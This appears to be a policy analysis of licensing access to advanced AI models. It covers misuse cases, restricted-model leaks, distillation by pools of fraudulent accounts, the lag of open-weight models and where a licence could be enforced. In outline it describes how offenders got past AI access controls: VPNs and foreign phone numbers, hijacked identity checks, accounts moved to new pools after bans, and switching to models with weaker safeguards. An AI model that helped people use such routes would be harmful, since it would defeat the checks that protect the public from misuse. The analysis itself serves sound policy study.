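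Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes, which vet users, because the wording of a request is no better a guide to intent in biology than in computer security. This assumes that a person's employer reveals more about their intent than their question does, and the cases only partly support that. In two of the five biology cases, researchers in state-supported programmes redesigned toxins with mostly medical stated aims, and nobody outside those programmes can say whether those were the real aims.

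A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The subscriber designed it to get round a legal requirement for a court order to obtain certain records. Anthropic mentions no false identity or reseller, so the subscriber probably used an ordinary account, the simplest route to access.

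An identity check would have confirmed that the consultant existed, and a government agency could have supplied a client reference if a licensing officer had asked for one. An American licensing body might still have refused a license after learning what the system was for, but a Malian one presumably would not have. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's engineering work but came too late to stop the surveillance, because the finished system runs on AI models installed on local machines.

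### How suspicious would the offenders have looked?

Several of the other offenders had backgrounds that would have looked respectable on an application form. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake news sites to a digital advertising agency in France. A group in China that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates studying computing and communications. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing with another for a job in offensive hacking. An honest security tester would use a record of rewards for reporting flaws to prove her profession. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have such a record, with legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

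Others would have been easy to refuse on paper, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. This works like a blunt licence that excludes whole countries, and the September cases show how some determined people got around it. Three Iranian state propaganda operations opened accounts with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Russian freelancers building software for attack drones routed their traffic through rented servers abroad.

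This shows that refusing access doesn't stop well-organised groups from getting it, though it may still stop others. A report on misuse leaves out people who gave up after being refused, just as a survey of armed prisoners leaves out people who gave up on getting a gun. Anthropic can now demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to be in such countries or reselling access, and it bans those that fail. If it published how many failed and how many of the same people came back, outsiders could estimate how much a stricter identity check helps.

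### Google and OpenAI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that state-linked hackers and criminals now get anonymous access to paid models on a large scale. They pool accounts, send requests through relays, and use software that opens new accounts automatically, often to exploit free trials. One group linked to China used a tool that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

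A company that bans such a group cuts off only part of its access. Withdrawing a single licence that covered every company would close all of the group's accounts at once. Such a licence would also make disposable accounts more expensive. Suppose, using hypothetical prices, that a reseller loses 100 accounts a week and can replace each one for $2 with an invented name and a temporary phone number. If each replacement instead required a $200 stolen identity good enough to pass a live check, the weekly cost would rise from $200 to $20,000. An intelligence agency could absorb that increase, but a cheap reseller with many small customers would struggle to.

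An identity check can work as designed and still give the wrong person an account. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other online services and then took over the approved sessions.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported the first case in which it believes criminals used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, one that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let an attacker who already had a password get past the second login step in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google found it and warned the maker, which may have prevented the attacks. The investigators were convinced that an AI model had helped because of features of the code, including an invented severity score. They don't think the model was Gemini, and they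 don't name another. The model could have been a competitor's product or one the criminals had downloaded, so it is impossible to say whether a licence would have covered this case.

OpenAI's cases from early 2026 involve less technical skill. They include romance scams, other frauds and several covert influence campaigns (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces that report, states that offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and may use different AI models at different stages.

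Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed everyone on the apps was human. The studio got access to Claude through resellers. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, so nothing in a single conversation revealed the fraud.

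A general licence would have covered the dating apps, but a licence for only the strongest models or for exploit-writing would not. Flirting convincingly doesn't require a frontier model, though, and the studio already used a smaller model to suggest replies for its human staff. If fraud and propaganda account for most of the harm from AI, the share of misuse within a licence's reach (*s*) is small for every version except a general licence. Under a general licence, offenders would have many adequate substitutes.

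### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

In the best-known failure of a restricted release, members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced its limited release. They got it through a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

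The group kept using the model regularly, though a source told Bloomberg that it did no cybersecurity work with the model, reportedly to avoid detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own. On this account, the model was diverted but not misused, since nobody is known to have used it to cause harm. However, the access controls had already failed, so it was the group's choice not to misuse the model.

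David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that about 40 companies had the model, so thousands of people probably had access to it. A hypothetical calculation supports him. If 5,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is more than 99 per cent. Lindner also said that China must already have broken in, but he offered no evidence beyond the forum's success.

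Anthropic now limits how many people an approved organisation can enrol for its more sensitive cybersecurity tiers. If an organisation enrols 25 people, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak, its overall risk is about 2.5 per cent. But two hundred such organisations would bring the total back to 5,000 people, making a leak almost certain. Licensing that works well for a few dozen organisations could therefore lead to regular leaks once it covers a whole industry.

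A government licence would probably not have prevented the April incident. The contractor's business was testing models, so it had a good reason to hold a licence, and a routine check on its staff would be unlikely to cover their membership of online forums. Close monitoring could have ended the access sooner. The forum's members were still using the model when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, which suggests that nobody had noticed them.

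A hostile state could use the same route more deliberately. Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, with their wages helping to fund the country's weapons programmes. If one of those employers later got approval to use a restricted model, it might enrol the operative along with its other staff.

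### Why the strongest models hardly appear

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the misuse in the September report took place on Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Supporters of licensing could treat this as a success, since the most capable models have the tightest controls, while sceptics could reply that criminals did not need those models.

Anyone can buy Fable, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos, so the comparison is not simply between restricted and unrestricted models. Fable's absence from the cases is evidence about refusals rather than vetting.

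There is some evidence that the controls hindered people. The criminal who took over other people's identity checks also attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and an American competitor's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models confined the work to two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. Only the first of these cases involved a model closed to the public. The other two were hindered by safeguards, which a company can use without licensing anyone.

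The sceptics also have good evidence. None of the hacking operations depended on a technique new to defenders. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and flaws that victims had not yet fixed, and some broke in within two or three hours. A stronger model might not have helped them much.

A count of zero is weak evidence for either side. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and was then offline for weeks, so offenders had little time to misuse it before the report's period ended in August. Mythos has few users. If one user in 10,000 misuses a model and gets caught, 5,000 users would produce half a case on average, and there would be about a 60 per cent chance of no cases even if the vetting had no effect.

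Probably each explanation is right about different people. The dating-app studio had no use for Mythos, while the criminal who attacked thirty AI companies plainly wanted something better than the public could buy. Some data that companies hold, or could collect, would show which group causes more of the harm:

| Evidence | If restriction prevented misuse | If offenders didn't need the restricted models |
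|---|---|---|
| Refused applications and failed break-in attempts | Many come from people caught misusing other models | Few do |
| What people did after a refusal from Fable | Their attacks failed or shrank | They finished the job with another model |
| Recorded attacks repeated on a test network with both classes of model | The restricted model breaks into far more systems | Both do about equally well |
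| Harm after an equally capable model becomes available without vetting | It rises sharply | It hardly changes |

The last row would be the most informative, because it measures harm to victims and doesn't depend on what one company can see, but it is the only one that requires the restriction to fail first. Companies could publish the data for the first two rows now. They should give rates per thousand users as well as totals, so that readers can compare a model offered to a small, vetted group of customers with one that millions of people use.

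### What company records leave out

A company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so its records are a poor guide to *s*. Suppose AI companies detect 1,000 cases in a year and miss another 1,000, while criminals commit 2,000 more with downloaded models. Every case in the companies' reports would involve an account that a general licence could cover, but the true share would be half. If the cases involving downloaded models were less harmful on average, the share weighted by harm would be higher than half, but the reports could not show whether they were.

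AI companies already cannot see everything that some offenders do. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for jamming radar and attacking air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic could see that the second model existed, but not most of what it did. The reselling platform for biologists reached Claude partly through a service that keeps no record of conversations. Businesses use that service for legitimate privacy reasons.

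Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in what those cases show. A report full of Chinese and Russian offenders may help an American company argue for the policies it wants, and one that recommends trusted access programmes supports a product the company sells. The cases can still be real, and outside groups helped uncover some of them. Investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI told it about one in Kenya. However, nobody outside Anthropic can check which cases it left out.

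Careless people are probably also overrepresented in the records. The Iranian propagandists took steps to hide their location, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution employed them. The hacktivist and the French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate left traces of their own servers. Offenders who made no such mistakes are less likely to appear in a report, and also the most likely to get past a licensing check.

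## Open-weight models and the limits of enforcement

Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer when export controls were applied to them in June 2026. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model for every user, because everyone who downloads it has a complete copy. Open-weight models are therefore the most obvious substitute for people a licensing body turns away, and the main test of premise 3.

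### What a company gives up when it publishes the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can identify its customers, record what they ask, refuse requests and close accounts. It can also repair a safeguard when someone finds a way round it, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, warns that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can remove the model's refusals, pass on copies and run them on computers that nobody monitors, so a licence for open models would mostly cover people who chose to apply for one.

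Some control remains when people use an open model through a hosting company, which can keep logs and ban customers. But several companies can host the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's rules can try another.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score on the same tests. Raschka (2026) made this comparison on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of general ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

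These figures grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag on release day matters more for licensing, because it is how long only closed models had the capability. Among the major releases that Raschka lists, that lag ranged from about two to six months.

Open models seem to lag closed models by more in hacking than in general capability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the top open model on their index of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). Its score matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In May, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four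 months on Epoch's general index. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

One possible reason for the difference is how some open models are trained. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3, an earlier model, mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, which would do less to improve its hacking skills.

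The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or not. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests that skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It outscored both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no lag on this test. The safeguards on the two American models may also have lowered their scores.

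It is hard to tell whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The best closed model could manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, which makes the lag about 4.4 months. But it was doubling every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

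The latest cyber results don't support that forecast. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held while both kinds of model have improved. Open models appear to trail closed ones by roughly two to six months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. These figures don't cover biology, where the lag could be quite different.

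### What it takes to run one

Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, as much memory as 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, and few criminals own anything close to that much hardware.

People without the hardware to run large open-weight models can rent it. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, on each attempt to break into a simulated company network. At advertised prices, an attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics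 card matched frontier models within a year.

Skill is a more lasting obstacle. An attacker has to choose victims, keep the model on track, avoid detection and turn stolen data into money. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of an exploit that steals files from anyone who visits a certain web page. The attacker still has to get people to visit it. But better models can take over more of these steps, so the obstacle shrinks with each release.

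### A licence buys time

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability and an open model matches it five months later. Without licensing, a criminal could try to get that capability from the closed model on the first day. A flawless licensing system would make him wait five months, after which it would no longer affect his access to that capability, though it might still keep him from newer ones. He would therefore always be five months behind the licence holders, and the benefit of licensing would depend on what they do with that time.

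The events of 2026 give a rough timeline for the ability to break into a company's network with little human help. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No defenders try to stop the intruder.

| 2026 | Release | What evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for a small group of defenders | One of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen |
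| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | A modest improvement on cyber tests |
| June | Zhipu publishes GLM-5.2 | Completes 11 of the 32 steps on average |
| July | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 | Completes 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models |
| Late August | Zhipu publishes GLM-5.3 | Reaches Mythos Preview's level, in Lambert's judgement |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro | Performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three newer, better-protected networks |

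The step counts for Kimi K3 are averages from NIST, the US standards agency, so they don't rule out occasional successes. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 did complete the simulated attack.

Defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and an open model of the same standard if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, or up to seven months if AISI's later result is the better guide. An open equivalent of Mythos 5 took just under five months to appear.

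### What defenders can do in five months

Someone has to find each software flaw, write a fix and distribute it, and then every user has to install it. Project Glasswing cost more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Money and a strong model speed up the earlier steps much more than installation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that well-run organisations repair a fifth of their remaining flaws each month, and slow ones, such as a hospital with old equipment, repair a twentieth. After five months the well-run organisations have repaired 67 per cent and the slow ones 23 per cent. Two more months of delay would raise those figures to 79 and 30 per cent. Help with installing fixes would do more for the slow organisations if it doubled their monthly rate, because they would then reach 41 per cent in the original five months.

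Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before the update reaches users, and can work out which flaw it repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who spend the five months publishing thousands of fixes therefore need to get them installed quickly too.

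People disagree about how much harm the delay prevented. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Lambert, who works on open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had already made that level of ability available to everyone and that little had changed. A run of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month Lambert was "nervous" about his argument but largely stood by it. He expected attacks to increase faster than before, without a sudden leap.

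A quiet month or two after GLM-5.3's release could mean that the capability was never very dangerous, so the delay achieved little, or that defenders used their head start well, so it achieved a lot. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether attackers using open models mostly failed on flaws that Anthropic's partners had repaired. Attackers have begun to use such tools. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

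### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can shorten the lag by distilling the closed model, which means training a smaller model to imitate its answers. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch, and companies routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly to Claude, and in a September 2026 report it accused seven Chinese AI developers of doing so since February.

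The largest case involved Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Between May and July 2026, people affiliated with the company exchanged more than 151 million messages and answers with Claude. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. They wanted Claude's written reasoning as well as its final answers, because reasoning is useful for training. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. Alibaba used the material to train three versions of Qwen.

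An identity check would have made this more expensive, but Alibaba could easily have afforded it. At $200 per convincing false identity, the hypothetical price used earlier for resellers, 5,000 accounts would have cost $1 million. A stricter licence would work better, because 5,000 unknown firms with no clients would look odd to anyone reading the applications. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. This is some of the best evidence that restricting access can lengthen the lag as well as keep out individual criminals.

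However, the restriction has to cover the model that competitors want to copy. They copied the Opus models, which anyone outside the excluded countries can buy. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when few of the answers concerned those subjects. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the copy. Licensing Mythos but not Opus would still let competitors copy Opus in this way.

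Developers who copy from other models can also target a dangerous skill directly. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles, then collected solutions from another American company's best model.

Nobody knows how much later the Chinese models would have appeared without copying. The number of exchanges is a poor predictor of how capable a model will be. Alibaba had over six times as many exchanges as Moonshot in the same three months, yet Moonshot and Zhipu made the open models that lead the recent cyber tests. Copying probably shortens the lag, but those companies must also be doing a lot of capable work themselves.

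### The case for open release and the case against

Some benefits of open models are hard to get any other way. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. No supplier can alter or withdraw the model once a business depends on it. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, needs access to the weights. On price, a Mozilla executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks at as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

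Open models also help defenders whom closed models refuse. In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had to investigate a break-in that involved OpenAI's models. The safeguards on leading American models blocked the work, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model. Penetration testers face the same problem, and an open model solves it without requiring them to apply for a licence. A fast licence would also have worked for Hugging Face, if it had obtained one before the break-in.

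The case against open release is that nobody can undo it. If a company discovers a month later that its model is better at hacking than it thought, it can't recall the copies. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems to be right about hospitals, but Delangue's argument is stronger for large software companies, which can scan their own code and update their products automatically.

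Many of the most appealing examples do not involve dangerous models. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone, and a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language. A rule that applied only to the strongest hacking models would not affect either group. It would affect Hugging Face's investigators, so their case is more important.

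The danger of releasing a model also depends on what people can already download. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored higher in general ability. A criminal gained little from Ergo unless it was better at some particular task or easier to run. The first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability weakens licensing far more than later models of similar ability.

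### Four places to enforce a licence

A government that wanted to keep a dangerous open model from unlicensed users could act against its developer, the sites that host the weights, the cloud companies that rent out computers, or the users themselves. The laws that apply to each differ across the three largest AI markets.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's decision to release | No general federal licence | No licence, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are open | Rules from 2023 require checks on many AI services offered to the public in China, but exempt developers who offer no such service |
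| Sites that host weights | Probably protected from most civil claims over what users upload, but not from federal criminal law | Must act when they learn of illegal content, though weights are not illegal in themselves | Must remove banned content; the authorities also block some foreign sites, including Hugging Face |
| Cloud companies | A 2024 proposal would have made them verify foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without completing it | No general duty to check which models customers run | Real-name registration for many online services |
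| Users | Break-ins are a crime; running a downloaded model is not | Members must outlaw break-ins, and supplying tools intended for them | Criminal law covers break-ins and supplying tools for them |

#### The developer's decision

This is the only one of the four points at which a government can act before copies exist. In the US, that would probably require Congress, and LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an older legal memo, concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Export controls worked against Anthropic in June because Anthropic hosts its models. The same rules generally exempt software that its maker has published for anyone to use, and open-weight models fit that description well. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

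The EU has more power over developers. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a risky model. A recall would stop official distribution in Europe but would not delete copies people already have. The threshold can also miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a developer can make up for less training by letting the model do more computing each time someone uses it. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24.

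A company can also delay a release voluntarily. In August 2026 Zhipu warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose registration requirements have no end date. Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over the model once it released the weights. Two weeks is long enough to repair a few urgent flaws. At the invented rate for well-run organisations, they would fix about a tenth of the total in that time.

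Moonshot and Zhipu have commercial reasons not to wait longer before publishing their models' weights. Publishing the weights lets other companies run a model on their own computers, so it can be used much more widely than its developer could afford to support alone. Scientific American suggests that this helps Moonshot compete with American companies that keep their weights private.

#### Sites that host weights

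Most people get open models from a few well-known sites, and a government could order the sites in its jurisdiction to remove a model. Removal would inconvenience casual users, but it would do little to stop the spread of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, since any of them could share it.

In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, in effect under a small private licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum as a torrent, which lets people share files without a central site. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. A model like Kimi K3 is much larger than LLaMA was, so it takes longer to share, but someone with a fast connection can still do it.

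Removal also puts honest users at risk. A reputable host can scan files for hidden malware and record who uploaded them, but someone who has to get the same model from an anonymous torrent has neither protection.

#### Cloud companies

Cloud companies are the most promising place to enforce a licence after release because the strongest models are so large. Someone who needs 44 graphics cards will probably rent them, and the owner of the cards could ask for identification. Ansari reviews proposals to have cloud companies check customers and keep records, much as banks do. He also examines 20 ways to control AI while people are using it, 15 of which rely on technology that large companies already use.

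But these proposals were designed mainly for training, which ties up thousands of chips for weeks and is easy to notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes registering advanced chips, checking who buys them and verifying where they end up, to stop very large training runs. A break-in needs far less computing, and an attempt that costs $46 looks like any other small job in a cloud company's records. To tell a break-in from other jobs, the company would have to inspect what its customers run, which would take away the privacy that led the hospital to choose an open model.

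Ansari also judges that none of the 20 methods is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The methods work best when whoever hosts the model cooperates and the user has limited resources. Those conditions would still cover many fraudsters and amateur hackers, at least until a model that fits on their own computers is good enough for their purposes.

#### Penalties for users

A country could make it a crime to run a powerful open model without a licence. The police would rarely discover the offence, because a model running on someone's own computer doesn't have to send data to anyone else. They face a similar problem with home-made guns. They would find the model after arresting someone for breaking into a computer system, which is already a crime. The extra charge might lengthen the sentence, or help prosecutors get a conviction when they can't prove the break-in.

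The new penalty would probably change the behaviour of law-abiding users most, since criminals already risk prison for what they do with the model. A student who had downloaded a model for a course would have to delete it or apply for a licence, and a company would have to check every copy its staff had made. A narrower law, against selling access to a model with its safeguards removed, would affect fewer law-abiding users. It would also be easier to enforce, because sellers have to advertise.

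### If only some countries adopt a licence

All four kinds of enforcement apply only within a country's borders, and the leading open models come from China. At the beginning of December, an American ban on open release would have removed Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months more advanced, would have remained available outside the United States. American criminals could have downloaded it from abroad.

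A licence on closed models has the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported that the June ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the directive, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Fable 5 was back within about two and a half weeks, but in the meantime Zhipu used the suspension to advertise GLM-5.2. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) sums up the pitch as "supply certainty", since no government or company can switch off a model that runs on the customer's own machines.

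An advertisement doesn't show that many customers moved. Businesses were already turning to open models because the best closed ones were expensive, so the effect of a two-week suspension would be hard to isolate. A permanent licensing requirement would give foreign customers a much stronger reason to leave, particularly those with little chance of approval. Once they left, American companies would no longer have records of their activity for investigators to use as evidence. The first to leave may include some of the people investigators would most like to watch.

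The problem would be smaller if China adopted similar rules. Chinese companies and hospitals also run software with flaws, and Zhipu's two-week pause suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes the danger seriously. But Moonshot and Zhipu gain customers by publishing their weights, and a Chinese government that wants them to catch up with American competitors has an obvious reason to let them continue. Without similar rules in China, a US licence can delay a criminal only until a Chinese developer releases a capable enough model, which took between five and seven months in 2026.

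## How much misuse a licence would prevent, and at what cost

Premise 6 is that the gain from a licence exceeds its cost. Nobody has measured either for AI, but a simple formula can show which assumptions matter most.

### A formula for the misuse prevented

The product introduced at the start, *s* × *d* × *n*, treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. In practice, a criminal who loses access to Claude may manage half of what he planned with a weaker model. To allow for this, let *r* be the share of the people stopped who find a substitute, and *f* the fraction of their intended harm that they can still do with it. Then *n* becomes 1 − *r* × *f*, and the share of all misuse harm that the licence prevents is

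*s* × *d* × (1 − *r* × *f*).

As before, *s* is the share of misuse harm done using the licensed models, and *d* is the chance that the licence stops or deters the person responsible.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that misuse does 100 units of harm a year, 60 of them through licensed models (*s* = 0.6), and that a licence stops or deters the people behind half of those 60 (*d* = 0.5). The licence could then prevent up to 30 units of harm. The actual number depends on how much harm those people can still do with a substitute.

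| Substitute | *r* | *f* | Harm still done, out of 30 units | Share of all misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 27% |
| Good | 0.7 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 13.2% |
| Near parity | 0.95 | 1 | 28.5 | 1.5% |

The same licence can move from the top row to the bottom as open models catch up. If it moved five months into an ability's first year, it would prevent about 12 per cent of the harm over that year.

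Stricter vetting would hardly help in the bottom row. Even if the licensing body were flawless, raising *d* from 0.5 to 1, the licence would prevent only 3 per cent of misuse. Making substitutes harder to find would help more. If *r* fell from 0.95 to 0.7 and nothing else in the row changed, the licence would prevent 9 per cent.

The result can also be negative, because *f* can be greater than 1. Heroin was more dangerous than the painkiller it replaced, and a private copy of an AI model could likewise be more dangerous than a Claude account, because nobody can interrupt its user halfway through an attack. If 70 per cent of the people blocked by the licence switched to private copies and each then did one and a half times the harm, the licence would increase misuse by 1.5 per cent. This is probably rare while open models lag behind frontier ones, but it could happen with offenders whom an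 AI company would otherwise have caught early.

### Which figures have evidence behind them

The value of *s* is mostly a guess, because companies can't count what people do with downloaded models. The figure of 0.6 is meant for a general licence, and would be far too high for one that covered only the Mythos models.

The evidence for *d* is better, though it comes from gun licensing. Missouri's permit law seems to have refused or deterred people who would have committed at least 15 per cent of the state's gun homicides, and the figure could be much higher. But people there had to apply in person to a sheriff, and many dangerous applicants had local criminal records, so a value of 0.5 for AI seems generous, particularly if state-backed groups do much of the harm.

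No AI company publishes what refused applicants did next, so *r*, the share of blocked misuse that moves elsewhere, is also a guess. After one Milwaukee shop stopped selling cheap handguns, other sources replaced at most about 40 per cent of the crime guns it had supplied. Downloading a model is easier than finding an illegal gun, which suggests that *r* is higher for AI.

For hacking, *f* is the best measured of the four, because evaluators run open and closed models against the same simulated networks. But a model that completes half the steps of a simulated attack might do no damage in a real one.

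Both *r* and *f* should describe only the people whom the licence stops, who aren't typical offenders. Suppose amateurs and professionals each do half of the harm within the licence's reach. The licence stops 80 per cent of the amateurs' harm, but 20 per cent of that happens anyway through substitutes. It stops only 20 per cent of the professionals' harm, and 90 per cent of that happens anyway. Averaging the two groups before applying the formula gives 13.5 per cent of misuse prevented, but treating them separately gives 19.8 per cent, because most of the people stopped are amateurs with poor alternatives. A survey of hardened criminals would therefore understate how useful a licence is.

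### Why one catastrophe can outweigh the average

A licence that made no difference to fraud could still be worth having if it prevented one engineered epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records, who estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

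An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people adds 1,200 expected deaths a year, and more if the epidemic is larger. Preventing 13.2 per cent of those deaths would save about 160 lives a year on average, and even the 1.5 per cent in the bottom row would save 18. In most years the licence would save nobody from an epidemic, so it would look like a failure until it prevented one.

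These forecasts may be too high. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 5.2 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Models have improved greatly since then. Forecasters thought that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, using models' test results. Its 11 outside reviewers gave similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

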